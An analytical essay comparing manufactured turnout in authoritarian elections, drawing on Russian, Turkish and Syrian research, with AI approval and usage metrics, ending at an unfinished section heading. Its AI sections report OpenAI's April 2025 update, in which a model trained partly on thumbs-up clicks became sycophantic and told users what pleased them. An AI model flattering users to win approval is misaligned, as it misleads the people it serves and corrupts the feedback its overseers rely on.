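# Manufactured participation in authoritarian elections and what it warns about AI systems scored by user approval

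## What do a turnout figure and an AI approval score measure?

Manufactured participation is voting, approval or use that the people who benefit from the count have caused, so that the count no longer shows what everyone else would freely do or say. The familiar cases come from authoritarian elections, where a government with no real prospect of losing may still pressure people to vote, frighten them, change who is on the electoral roll, invent ballots or control what voters know, and then present the total as proof that the country supports it.

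Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also collect numbers that stand for consent. People who use a chatbot can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and on some sites they can vote for the better of two answers. The company also counts their visits and questions. High numbers look like approval, much as a full polling station does, which raises the question of whether similar methods inflate them. The answer depends largely on what the numbers are fractions of.

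### Turnout and vote share

Turnout is the number of ballots cast divided by the number of people counted as entitled to vote. Vote share is a candidate's or party's votes divided by all valid votes.

A turnout figure depends on which population the ballots are divided by. International IDEA's *Voter Turnout Database Codebook* (2018), the guide to a worldwide dataset that an intergovernmental body in Stockholm maintains, gives two versions. The standard figure divides by registered voters. The alternative divides by the voting-age population, a rough estimate of everyone old enough to vote, including people whom the law bars from voting. Rolls can list the same person twice or keep the names of people who have died or emigrated, and in some countries the roll has more names than the estimated number of adults. FairVote's *Voter Turnout* gives an example from the United States in which two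 friends remember turnout in the same New York election as 53 percent and around 60 percent. Both are right, because the first figure divides the ballots by eligible residents and the second divides the same ballots by registered voters. About 13 percent more people were eligible than had registered.

International IDEA includes everyone who voted in the numerator of its turnout figure, even those who cast a blank or invalid ballot, so a person who goes to the polling station only to spoil a ballot raises turnout as much as an enthusiastic voter does. Turkey's 1983 election, which only three parties could contest, had a high rate of invalid votes. *From Mobilized to Autonomous Voting*, a chapter on Turkish elections from 1961 to 2002, suggests that some of the people who cast them, and so counted towards turnout, were protesting against the exclusion of the other parties.

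In a free election, observers usually read high turnout as a sign of interest and trust, and low turnout as a sign of apathy or mistrust. Vote share shows which of the available candidates voters preferred. Both readings are unreliable unless we know what brought people to the polls. Paulin and Tucker left every country classed as "not free" out of their comparison in *Voter Turnout in the 2024 Global Elections Super-Cycle Year* because coercion, incentives or fraud may inflate turnout to give a show of legitimacy. Eighty percent turnout may therefore be decent evidence of public trust in one country and very weak evidence of it in another.

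### The scores that AI companies use

An approval-based metric is calculated from users' judgements of an AI system, and an engagement metric from how much people use it. Both affect decisions, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has given the fullest description of how they do so.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. This rating, called the reward, combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company had already acknowledged using such clicks to teach its models how to behave in its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*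 (2025), published a few days before the longer account. A click can therefore help to change the chatbot as well as record an opinion of it.

OpenAI also used the same clicks to decide whether to release a model. It gave candidate models to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. It launched the April update because those users seemed to like it, although some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. Within days, it began withdrawing the update because the model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

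Votes between two answers have a more public use in rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Rankings of this kind convert thousands of such choices into ratings like those of chess players. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, then on the usual scale

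P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means that voters pick the higher-rated model about 64 percent of the time. Companies like to mention a high place when they launch a model.

Engagement metrics are simpler. Active users are the distinct people who used a service at least once in a day, week or month, and companies quote the total to investors. Return visits show how many of those people came back. Product teams watch this number for signs that a change has made the service more or less attractive. Logged queries are the requests a system received. An employer who has paid for an AI tool can count them per employee, and some set targets.

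A thumbs-up rate is like a vote share reported without turnout. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, users rate 20 of them, and 15 of the ratings are thumbs-up. Approval is 75 percent, but users approved only 1.5 percent of all the answers, and people who rate answers may differ a good deal from people who don't. A total of active users is like a count of voters reported without the number of eligible voters, since nobody keeps a roll of the people entitled to use a chatbot. It also isn't a measure of approval, because nobody has asked those users a question they could answer no to.

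### Voluntary and mobilised participation

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a vote that somebody else procured counts as participation. According to Hutter and Lorenzini (2017) in *Political participation*, most definitions require the activity to be voluntary, meaning that nobody forces or pays the citizen to take part. They add that voluntariness is a matter of degree.

Huntington and Nelson (1976) gave a wider definition in *No easy choice*, a book on developing countries. According to Zenginkuzucu's (1998) summary in *Patterns of Political Participation in Post-1980 Turkey*, they counted any activity by private citizens intended to influence government decisions, including activity that other people had mobilised or manipulated. Mobilised participants act in ways designed to influence the government, but they have no personal interest in the effect and may not even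 be aware of it. They take part because of a tie to a traditional leader, a patron who hands out favours, or a party machine.

The person who intends to influence the government may be the landlord and not the voter. Booth, in *Political Participation in Latin America*, drops the requirement that participants intend such influence, and defines participation as behaviour that influences, or attempts to influence, the distribution of public goods. Helping to keep a regime stable counts, whatever the person intended. Similarly, a chatbot user's click may shape the next model even if the user only wanted to express brief annoyance.

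In 1976 the political scientists Jerry Hough and D. Richard Little pointed out that, by the numbers alone, Soviet citizens often took part in politics more than citizens of Western democracies did. Donald Barry replied that this was "sham participation at best". T. H. Rigby said the difference was whether people could organise and speak in public against their leaders. In a draft paper reviewing the debate, *Conceptualizing Political Participation in the USSR*, Hahn (1984) agreed with those who saw differences of degree and argued that citizens' direct contacts with local officials deserved study. But Hahn also found that virtually nobody in the debate thought Soviet elections were an important channel for participation. Rigby's criterion seems the most useful, because we can ask of any count of approval whether people could have refused to take part, or said no, without suffering for it.

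It is hard to observe who would have stayed home if free to do so, so researchers look for signs of pressure in turnout totals. The political scientist Ergun Özbudun reasoned that turnout should rise with prosperity where people decide for themselves, and that poor districts should turn out more where local notables deliver the votes. Turkey in 1969 fitted the second pattern. Turnout was 68 percent in rural areas and 56 percent in urban ones, and among rural areas the poorer provinces voted more (a correlation of −0.45 between income and turnout). By 1995 the rural correlation was +0.53, which *From Mobilized to Autonomous Voting* interprets as a decline in mobilised voting. The chapter also finds that turnout was higher in 1973 where one party dominated, and slightly lower there by 1995. These links are weak, and even in 1973 dominance accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation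 in turnout. All of these figures describe districts and do not show why any individual voted, and the chapter accepts that real voters have mixed motives.

Turkey also made voting compulsory in 1983 and set a fine for not voting, though the chapter's author found no report that officials had ever imposed it. Turnout rose, but the chapter treats most of the new voters as autonomous because the law made them vote without steering them to a party. A government can therefore pressure people to vote without influencing their choice, and a regime that wants a high vote share needs to do both.

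Participation can be mobilised without being manufactured. A volunteer who knocks on doors before an election is mobilising people, but they remain free to refuse, and Hutter and Lorenzini include being asked among the ordinary reasons citizens take part. Participation becomes manufactured when those who gain from the figure interfere with the free choice it is supposed to record, or count votes without involving the voter at all.

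### One district, several routes to a better result

The routes are easier to tell apart in a hypothetical district with 1,000 registered voters. Left alone, 400 of them vote, 300 for the incumbent. Employers then pressure 100 more people into voting for the incumbent. Officials add 100 ballots for the incumbent in the names of people who stayed home. Finally, they remove 200 non-voters from the roll.

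| Step | Names on the roll | Ballots | For the incumbent | Turnout | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People vote freely | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 40% | 75% |
| Employers press 100 more to vote | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 50% | 80% |
| Officials invent 100 ballots | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 60% | 83% |
| Officials strike off 200 non-voters | 800 | 600 | 500 | 75% | 83% |

The incumbent can now announce 75 percent turnout and 83 percent of the vote, although the number of people who freely voted for the incumbent is still 300. Shortening the roll raises turnout but doesn't change vote share. Fear can raise vote share without changing turnout. If 50 of the 100 opposition voters had voted for the incumbent out of fear, turnout would have stayed at 75 percent and vote share would have reached 92 percent.

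A fifth route is to change what people want or believe. In the untouched district, suppose months of one-sided television persuade 200 people who would have stayed at home that the incumbent deserves their vote. Now 600 people vote, 500 of them for the incumbent. Turnout is 60 percent and vote share 83 percent, the same result that pressure and invented ballots produced together. No one could tell from the totals alone which had happened. Each of the 200 would also truthfully say that the vote was their own. Ordinary campaigning changes minds too, so whether this counts as manufactured depends on facts the vote count doesn't include, above all whether people had a fair chance to hear the other side.

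A chatbot's thumbs-up rate could rise for similar reasons. The company might have improved the answers. But a manager might have told staff to rate the tool highly, someone might have written a script to click thumbs-up, unhappy users might have left and no longer be counted, or training might have made the model better at pleasing people than at helping them. Some of these possibilities are much better documented than others.

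### When an electoral mechanism carries over to AI

Resemblances are easy to find, so the comparison needs a test. An electoral mechanism carries over to AI only if evidence from AI itself shows the same kind of actor, incentive and distortion. The actor must have power over the people who produce the figure, over what those people know, or over the count. The actor must also gain from the figure itself, even when people's satisfaction has not improved. The distortion must be a gap between the figure and what people would freely do or say, and it must arise in the same way as in the election.

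An employer who sets a target for staff use of an AI tool can pressure staff to use it, and has an incentive to do so if they have promised results to a board. This makes the parallel with manufactured turnout plausible, but it holds only if the target causes staff to run queries they would not otherwise have run. If staff use the tool because it saves them an hour a day, the target has not distorted the usage figure.

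The test is deliberately narrower than Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for improving it. Goodhart's law applies to exam results and hospital waiting times as well as to elections, so finding it in an AI score would not show that elections are especially relevant to AI. To show that, the AI score would have to have become misleading in the same way as the turnout figure.

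## Why do rulers who cannot lose inflate turnout, and what does it cost them?

In September 2026 Russia's ruling party, United Russia, won about 350 of the 450 seats in the lower house of parliament. Officials announced a turnout of 59 percent and gave the party 57.9 percent of the vote. Jussi Lassila and Margarita Zavadskaya of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs found both figures implausibly high compared with independent pre-election polls (*Russia's 2026 State Duma election*, 2026). The winner was never in doubt, since the authorities had kept even the one openly anti-war party off the ballot. Lassila and Zavadskaya argue that the Kremlin needed citizens to vote but feared the political interest that a real campaign stirs up.

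More than 80 percent of authoritarian regimes hold elections, according to *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections* (Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen, 2024). The political scientist Alberto Simpser points out in an abstract, reproduced in The Dish's *Rigging The Vote* (2010), that many manipulated elections end in overwhelming victories. Rulers who cheated only to win would cheat mainly in close races and stop once they were safely ahead.

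### What a landslide is for

Simpser (2013) argues in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* that a huge margin conveys strength. For a regional boss deciding whether to back a rival to the president, his own opinion of the president matters less than what he expects the other bosses to do, because revolting alone would be suicidal. If the president wins 80 percent of the vote, the boss concludes that the others will probably stay loyal, and they conclude the same about him. Bureaucrats, trade unions, businesspeople and opposition voters deciding whether to bother voting all reason in a similar way. On this theory, the fraud can work even if everyone knows about it, because getting away with it shows that the ruler is in control.

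Beatriz Magaloni reached a related view by studying Mexico, where the Institutional Revolutionary Party held regular elections and governed for most of the twentieth century. *Voting for Autocracy* (2006) explains how such a party uses elections to keep its factions together and to divide and deter its opponents. The party can also win its huge majorities with real votes, by governing well enough and spending enough money on voters, and these majorities frighten would-be rivals more than ones that officials have made up.

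Other theories explain why rulers hold elections but do much less to explain why they inflate turnout. An election can give a ruler information, such as which districts are unhappy and which local officials are popular or useless. It can also help divide the spoils. In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008), Magaloni starts from the problem that allies have little reason to trust a dictator's promises, because nobody can make the dictator keep them. Parties and elections make the promises more believable, since allies who feel cheated can use them against the dictator. Rulers may also win over opposition figures with seats, or use a defeat to leave office alive. None of these purposes requires exaggerated turnout, and exaggerating it ruins the information an election provides.

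Leventoğlu and colleagues try to reconcile the theories by separating a ruler's strength from the ruler's popularity, which much of the earlier work had conflated. Strength is the capacity to coerce, which the ruler knows better than anyone else. Popularity is how satisfied citizens are. This knowledge is spread among them, so even the ruler has to find it out. People may be wrong about either. Their mathematical model has a ruler, an elite that might stage a coup and citizens who might revolt, and it doesn't fix the order in which they bargain.

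In the model, what the ruler does then depends on how strong and popular people believe the ruler to be. A ruler thought strong and popular holds an election to display that popularity. One thought strong but unpopular holds an election to find out how much support there really is. If support is low and the ruler really is strong, the ruler keeps the result private and announces a fraudulent victory. A ruler thought popular but weak holds an election only if actually strong, because a weak ruler would rather not risk it. A ruler thought both weak and unpopular holds no election and shows strength by handing out power and money instead.

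So deliberate fraud is mostly committed by strong rulers who have discovered that people don't like the government. The model also shows a problem with the argument that rulers commit fraud to look strong. A popular ruler would win without fraud, and if announcing a false result were enough to look strong, a weak ruler could do it too. This objection seems good to me, but it assumes that a ruler can falsify a result alone, when in practice thousands of officials have to go along with it.

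### Belief and obedience

Some scholars think rulers want a high turnout figure because it makes their rule look legitimate. Others doubt that public belief matters much. In *Ambiguities after Asad*, the political scientist Lisa Wedeen (2000) studies the cult of Hafiz al-Asad, who ruled Syria from 1970 to 2000 and whom the state media praised as a father and a gallant knight. She argues that the regime needed Syrians to act as if they believed this praise, whether or not they did.

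*Acting "As If"* recounts a story Wedeen heard during fieldwork, in which a visiting officer orders soldiers to describe their dreams of the night before. One says he saw the leader's face in the sky and the soldiers climbing ladders of fire to kiss it. Another says he saw the leader crush the sun in his hands. The sillier the performance, the more plainly it showed that the regime could make people perform. Seeing others comply also made each person feel more alone in not believing. Syrians fought that isolation with jokes and satirical television, but people who laughed at the slogans still repeated them, which was what mattered to the regime.

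On this account, a voter who goes to the polls in a meaningless election has already given the government what it wants. This extends Wedeen's argument, which concerns posters, parades and speeches more than ballots. But it would explain more directly than strength or legitimacy why a ruler might care about turnout itself. In a later preface (2015) to *Ambiguities of Domination*, the book that came out of the Syrian research, Wedeen questions whether legitimacy is useful at all for understanding such regimes.

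A survey experiment in Russia gives some reason to keep the idea. FREE Policy Briefs' *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?* (2026) describes how researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 1,603 voters to judge an imaginary government just after an election. They randomly divided the voters into five groups. One group heard nothing about the result. Two heard only the turnout, either 38 or 66 percent. The other two heard one of those figures and that the leading party had won 72 percent of the vote.

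Respondents who heard the low turnout figure trusted the government 0.77 points less, on a ten-point scale, than those who heard nothing. Hearing the high figure raised trust by 0.68 points. Both effects were modest, at around a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding the 72 percent vote share made no statistically detectable difference, whether turnout was low or high. This might be because turnout matters more than vote share, or because 72 percent was close to the roughly 65 percent that respondents remembered the party winning last time.

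Only supporters of United Russia changed their minds. Hearing about high or low turnout did not change how much opposition supporters trusted the government, and it did not sway people who thought officials often miscounted votes. So a high figure seems to reassure people who already supported the government. If it affects anyone else, it would have to do so through the fear or resignation that Simpser and Wedeen describe, which the researchers did not measure.

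The experiment also suggests why a ruler would find it hard to stop inflating turnout. Respondents compared the announced figure with the turnout they remembered, and trust fell when the new figure was lower. Each inflated result therefore raises the turnout that the next election has to match. A government that announced 66 percent last time may lose trust by truthfully reporting 50 percent, even if 50 percent would once have looked respectable.

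### How subordinates deliver too much

According to Rundlett and Svolik (2016), in *Deliver the Vote! Micromotives and Macrobehavior in Electoral Fraud*, most electoral fraud is committed by local operatives rather than the ruler, and each operative decides whether to take the risk. The ruler wants only enough fraud to win. The operatives want to be on good terms with the winner, and their separate decisions may add up to an amount of fraud that suits nobody.

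The model works like this. Each official runs one district and can see how popular the ruler is there, though not in the country as a whole. The official can add a fixed share of votes, F, by cheating. If the ruler wins, the official receives a reward, w, for every unit of vote share in the district, real or fake. If the ruler loses, an official who cheated pays a penalty, c, for every unit of fake votes. Let p be the official's estimate of the chance that the ruler wins. Cheating then pays if

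p × w × F > (1 − p) × c × F

which simplifies to p > c / (w + c). What the ruler needs doesn't appear anywhere in this condition. The official asks only whether the ruler is likely to win, and judges it from support in the district, which tends to move with support elsewhere.

The original article had an error in how it worked out the best reward for the ruler to offer. Gieczewski, Rundlett and colleagues (2024) published a correction, which leaves the main argument standing and gives a new worked example. Cheating adds 20 points in a district, local support differs from national support by up to 10 points either way, and the penalty is 1. If the ruler values victory at 70, the best reward is 3.62. An official will then cheat if the ruler has at least a 22 percent chance of winning, and that means anyone whose district gives the ruler about 29 percent or more. Putting different levels of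 national support into the example gives these results:

| Genuine support | Extra points needed to reach half | Officials who cheat | Points added | Announced result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 35 | none | 0 | 15% |
| 33% | 17 | about 72% | 14 | 47% |
| 45% | 5 | all | 20 | 65% |
| 70% | none | all | 20 | 90% |

The ruler with 33 percent support loses. The result would have been 53 percent if every official had cheated, but more than a quarter of them looked at their own districts and decided not to risk it. The ruler with 45 percent needs 5 more points and gets 20. Officials can cheat safely for a ruler who cannot lose, because they have no reason to fear being on the losing side, so the ruler with 70 percent ends up with 90 percent despite needing no help.

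This also helps answer the objection that a weak ruler could fake a landslide as easily as a strong one. In the example, a ruler with 15 percent support gets no fraud, however much the ruler wants it. An inflated result would then be some evidence of strength, since it shows that officials across the country expected the ruler to survive.

But the overshoot depends on paying officials for every extra vote. In *Fraud-proofing Beyond Election Monitors*, a paper that builds on the same idea, officials choose how much to cheat and the ruler chooses what to reward. The ruler's cheapest scheme is to reward officials for carrying their district, with nothing extra for a bigger margin. Officials then don't cheat in districts the ruler has already won, and in districts just short of a win they add only enough votes to win. If real rulers reward bigger margins anyway, they may have set the wrong incentives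 by accident, or they may want the bigger margins for the reasons Simpser gives. In the second case, some of the apparent waste is deliberate.

Rundlett and Svolik looked for traces of the herd behaviour in precinct results from Russia's 2011 and 2012 elections. Their model implies more fraud where the ruler is more popular, and they found a matching pattern of anomalies, which they call preliminary support. Koenig (2019) objects that if the national result is nearly certain, models of this kind should have officials cheating heavily everywhere, yet the amount of manipulation differs a great deal between Russian regions. Rundlett and Svolik would reply that officials judge the ruler's chances from the support around them. That is plausible when an election's outcome is somewhat open, but less plausible when officials have watched the same president win for twenty years.

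There is better evidence on what the Kremlin rewards. It has in effect appointed Russia's regional governors since 2005 and, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars on the region, has mostly left them to get out the vote. *Subnational Appointments in Authoritarian Regimes* (Reuter and Robertson, 2012) found that governors who delivered votes for the ruling party were more likely to keep their posts. *Vote Mobilization, Economic Performance and Gubernatorial Appointments in Russia* (Reuter and Turovsky, 2022) extended the record to 2020 and found that governors were more likely to stay when the regime had won a high vote share in their region, whether in regional, parliamentary or presidential elections. High turnout was also associated with reappointment. Falling unemployment and rising investment may have helped too, but those results depended on the statistical method.

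A correlation like this doesn't prove that the governors cheated. A popular governor will probably deliver more votes honestly, and may deserve to keep the job. But Moscow sees the announced figure, which a governor can reach by winning votes or by inventing them. Either way, the governor has little reason to stop at the number the president needs.

### What the ruler loses

The most obvious thing rulers lose is knowledge of what people think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a dictator's dilemma: the more a ruler frightens people, the less they reveal about what they think, so the ruler can't tell supporters from people who are only pretending. Political scientists call this pretence preference falsification, which means stating a view one does not hold because the true one seems risky to state. An election might get around this by letting people answer in secret. But Higashijima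 (2022), in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box*, points out that the ruler must then choose between heavy manipulation, which guarantees a big win but ruins the information the election could have provided, and a cleaner election, which is informative but might go badly.

In the worked example above, the ruler could announce an inflated result and still learn the true one. Whenever the announced result is above about 59 percent, every official must have added 20 points, so the ruler can subtract 20 to get the true figure. Real officials add different amounts, and they have every reason to hide how much they added, even if the ruler asks, because those who cheated most have just been promoted for it.

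Higashijima describes how rulers can manipulate elections too much or too little. Too much hides the ruler's true strength from opponents as well, who may then misjudge it and turn public anger into protest. Mass protests after elections in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan in the 2000s drove out all three leaders. Too little can reveal a weakness that nobody had been sure of. Algeria's president called the country's first multiparty election in 1991, an Islamist party swept it, and the army staged a coup that led to civil war. Rulers with money can partly avoid the problem by buying real support. Kazakhstan under Nursultan Nazarbaev relied less on blatant fraud by the late 2000s than in the 1990s.

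A false figure does not protect a ruler who believes it. East Germany's government announced nearly unanimous support in local elections in May 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened six months later.

A ruler who inflates turnout can also lose the loyalty of supporters who find out. Reuter and Szakonyi (2020), in *Electoral Manipulation and Regime Support*, tested this in face-to-face interviews with 2,010 Russians in 48 regions soon after the 2016 parliamentary election. Each respondent heard about an imaginary United Russia candidate who wanted better schools and new roads and had adopted two disabled children. A quarter of respondents heard only this. The others also heard that the candidate had given voters presents, threatened colleagues into voting, or organised a "carousel", in which people are bused between polling stations to vote several times. All then rated how likely they were to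 vote for the candidate, from 1 to 5.

The average fell from 3.35 to 2.69, and the carousel lowered it most. Hearing of any of the three practices cut the share of strong United Russia supporters who would probably or definitely vote for the candidate from 62.8 to 29.5 percent. The share fell from 46.9 to 26.5 percent among weak supporters and from 29.2 to 15.7 percent among opposition supporters. The share of strong supporters who would probably or definitely refuse to vote for the candidate rose from about one in ten to more than four in ten.

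Support for the candidate started higher among strong supporters, so it had more room to drop. Reuter and Szakonyi checked for this and still found a larger proportional drop in that group, though the difference is smaller than the raw points suggest. By these percentages, among voters who had been willing to vote for the candidate, the candidate lost 53 percent of strong supporters, 43 percent of weak supporters and 46 percent of opposition voters.

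Their explanation is that loyal supporters had the most to learn. In the same survey, 47 percent of respondents gave the 2016 election one of the top two marks out of five for honesty, and people who backed Putin or the party were more likely to rate it highly. The news about the candidate had the largest effect on those who had believed elections were honest. It had less effect on people who read political news online, which was practically the only place Russians could have come across reports of fraud.

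I find this persuasive about what supporters would do if they accepted the news. But the interviewers presented the cheating as something that had become known, so respondents had no chance to dismiss it as enemy propaganda, as many real supporters surely would. It is also easier to abandon an imaginary local politician than a president, especially in a survey, where doing so has no consequences. Reuter and Szakonyi ran a similar experiment with 1,600 adults in 2018, again with a fictional candidate, and report that the findings held up.

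This result and the 2026 experiment together point to a problem for any ruler who wants both a huge turnout figure and a trusting public. High turnout reassured the ruling party's supporters and people who thought the count was honest, but those same people react most strongly to evidence of fraud. The show of strength Simpser describes can survive exposure of the fraud, and may even need some, but the reassurance depends on supporters not finding out. That would explain why governments that cheat also work so hard to look as if they don't.

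Rochlitz (2016) argues that when the Kremlin rewards governors for winning elections, it may be keeping outdated industries alive for political reasons. The short-run benefits of holding elections could therefore come with serious long-run economic costs. Governors who expect Moscow to judge them on votes also have less reason to govern well.

### Do AI companies have the same reasons?

AI companies want high usage figures. In its August 2025 statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI denied trying to hold people's attention. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that they found the product useful. This is a mild version of the claim that use shows endorsement.

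Three months later, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that the head of ChatGPT had warned staff in October of severe competitive pressure. An accompanying memo listed goals, including raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The company had made a target of the kind of figure it had described as a sign of usefulness. The goal doesn't contradict the August denial, because a person who opens ChatGPT for one minute every morning counts as a daily active user but spends hardly any time on it.

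The motive resembles the one Simpser describes. Investors, software developers and job seekers all have reason to side with the company they expect others to choose, and a large number of users helps form that expectation. But unlike a ruler who cannot lose, OpenAI has competitors. It set its goal because it was worried about them, and its users could switch to another chatbot within minutes. In that respect it looks more like a party in a close race, which has an ordinary reason to want more votes.

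The memo is evidence of an actor with an incentive, which meets two of the test's three parts. It isn't evidence of the third, a distortion, because the company could have reached 5 percent growth by making ChatGPT more accurate.

Overshooting carries over even less well. The ruler in Rundlett and Svolik's model needs half the vote, so anything beyond that is surplus. A company has no such threshold, and it is hard to say what too many users would mean to it. The subordinate's position could carry over, though. Suppose a manager judges a product team by return visits, and more people come back after the team starts ending every answer with a tempting question. The team can report the increase truthfully, but the manager can't tell from the figure whether the answers got better or the questions got harder to resist. The Kremlin has the same difficulty interpreting a governor's turnout.

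The manager can also find out by asking users whether they got what they came for, having experts test the answers, or removing the tempting question for some users and seeing what they miss. A ruler who has frightened the pollsters and closed the newspapers can't do much of this. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's testers gave it the kind of warning a dictator lacks, but the company went with the users' scores.

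## How do employers get reluctant people to vote, and is AI use inflated the same way?

A Russian governor whose job depends on turnout has to reach people who would rather stay at home on election day, and most of them have an employer. In workplace mobilisation, employers press their staff to vote and often check that they did. Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi describe an example in *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout in Russia*. An electronics factory in Ryazan declared the Sunday of the March 2012 presidential election a working day, and supervisors told staff, on the factory's letterhead, to get absentee ballots and vote at work. News outlets reported that the factory was threatening to dismiss people who did not vote for Vladimir Putin. Such pressure was common in that election, and the factory stood out mainly because it put the order in writing.

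When employers set targets for AI use, the same kind of pressure could inflate their query counts. Researchers have checked this at one Chinese company by reading the queries its staff typed.

### Which firms take part, and whom they can press

Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, in *Political Machines at Work*, treat workplace mobilisation as a kind of sale, in which a manager sells the ruler the votes of the staff. The ruler offers the firm something, such as a state contract, a tax break or protection from a penalty. The manager weighs the offer against the cost of mobilising people, which includes lost working hours, resentment among the staff and, if the manager dislikes the ruling party, a bad conscience. The sale goes ahead if

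cost to the employer ≤ favour from the ruler ≤ value of the votes to the ruler

so a ruler will start with firms where the cost is low or where the manager badly needs the state's goodwill.

Large firms are easy to mobilise because one bus or one meeting reaches many voters. State-owned firms and firms that sell to the state have a lot to lose by refusing. So do mines and factories, because they can't easily move to another region if the governor sends in inspectors. Managers who already support the ruling party need the least persuading.

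The manager also needs power over the staff. Managers can threaten to dismiss workers, and many Russian firms, like their Soviet predecessors, also provide housing, nursery places, health care and cheap holidays. A worker who falls out with the manager could lose several of these benefits at once. People in a town with a single large employer, or whose skills are useful only to one firm, are similarly vulnerable.

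Frye and his colleagues tested these ideas by interviewing senior managers at 922 firms in 15 regional capitals around the parliamentary election of December 2011. The results supported most of them. Political activity at work was more common in large firms, in firms that depended on the state, in industry and mining, in firms that gave workers benefits besides wages, and in firms whose manager supported the ruling party. The evidence about the local job market was mixed.

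### How employers check

A threat works only if the employer can tell who obeyed. The secret ballot hides which party people chose, but anyone standing near the polling station can see who turned up. Employers can therefore enforce a demand to vote more easily than a demand to vote a certain way.

In 2011 the head doctor of a hospital in Bryansk asked staff to take absentee ballots and vote in the hospital's clinic. In the republic of Mari El, representatives of an energy company sat in a polling station and noted which employees came. Many firms drove their workers to the polls. One regional government considered the practice so normal that it posted a news report about it on its website.

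Some employers try to find out how their workers voted. Workers who think their employer might find out have a reason to vote as instructed, even if nobody checks. In a survey just after the March 2012 election, 33 percent of workers thought their employer might be able to discover how they had voted.

### How many workers felt pressure in 2011

Twenty-four percent of the firms reported political activity in the workplace during the 2011 campaign. This meant endorsing a party, inviting staff to join one, handing out campaign material, lending candidates a room or holding a campaign event. A firm could have done all five without pressuring staff or telling anyone to vote. But a manager who had threatened staff would probably not have told an interviewer.

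Workers gave a similar figure when Frye and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,600 Russians about two weeks after the election. Of those with jobs, 25 percent said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted. The share was 37 percent among federal government employees, 30 percent in state enterprises and 22 percent in private ones. Only 11 percent of workers said their employer had tried to influence which party they chose, so the pressure was mostly about turnout.

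People may be afraid to tell even a pollster that their job depends on voting. The researchers therefore used a list experiment, a survey method that estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any respondent revealing their own. They randomly split respondents into two groups. The first group saw three things that might affect their job security, benefits or income in the coming year: their performance at work, the Russian economy and trade with China. The second group saw the same three plus their decision to vote in the election. Respondents said only how many of the items applied to them.

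The average was 1.76 in the first group and 1.91 in the second. Because people were randomly assigned to see the shorter or longer list, the difference of 0.15 means that an estimated 15 percent thought voting or staying at home would affect their job or income.

This figure comes closer to measuring coercion than the other two, but the question covered rewards as well as punishments, and a few respondents may have counted voting only because they thought elections affect wages. The 25 percent is probably the better estimate of how many workers heard from their employer about voting, and the 15 percent of how many expected it to matter to them.

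### Whether people listen to their boss

These figures don't show that the pressure changed what anyone did, since some of the workers would have voted anyway. To test whether employers' appeals are persuasive, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi ran an experiment within a survey of 4,200 Russians after regional elections in 2014. They varied who asked people to vote (an employer, a party activist or a local official) and what that person offered or threatened.

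Respondents reacted most strongly to employers. Threats worked better than gifts overall, but threatening to punish the whole workplace if too few people voted was much more effective than threatening an individual. Individual threats worked slightly better than gifts but worse than simply asking. They were most effective when they came from an employer, which makes sense because employers, unlike party activists, can sack people.

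Frye and colleagues give little attention to the result about whole workplaces, but it may explain why this kind of pressure can take employers fairly little effort. If low turnout could cost everyone a bonus, coworkers have a reason to nag each other to vote, and the manager doesn't have to watch each person. Someone who would happily defy the boss may be less willing to let down their coworkers.

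*Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout* (Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi 2019), a later version, added an experiment in Venezuela. There too, voters responded more to employers than to party activists. The effect was stronger among people who were vulnerable to losing their jobs and people whose social lives centered on work. Job vulnerability gives employers power over voters, and social ties at work give them a way of knowing what voters did, both of which party activists usually lack.

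Both experiments measured how people responded to an appeal in a survey, and people can easily say they would vote and then not do it. The Russian survey also found that people whose employers had pressed them were more likely to report voting. This is consistent with employer pressure raising turnout, but employers may concentrate on reliable voters, and people whose bosses told them to vote have an obvious reason to say they did.

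Employers outside Russia also mobilise voters. Reuter, Szakonyi and Frye ran surveys after elections in eight lower- and middle-income countries and found workplace mobilisation in a range of them. Employees often regarded it as coercive. It can raise turnout where officials have power over employers and employers have power over staff. But many voters think it improper, so the government can lose support among people who were never targeted. This agrees with the experiment in which Russians turned against an imaginary candidate who had threatened colleagues into voting. George Washington University's *Workplace Politics* (2025), a summary of the three researchers' book, adds that politicians can most easily recruit managers who depend on the state, can't move their assets or can easily replace workers.

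American employers also try to influence their workers' politics, but how safely workers can ignore them differs from place to place. Frye and his colleagues expect their findings to apply mainly where the law gives workers little protection. But they also argue that a polite reminder from a manager always carries some hint of a threat. That claim seems too strong for someone with a union, a labour court and other job offers, but about right for a nurse in a town with one hospital.

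### The campaign of September 2026

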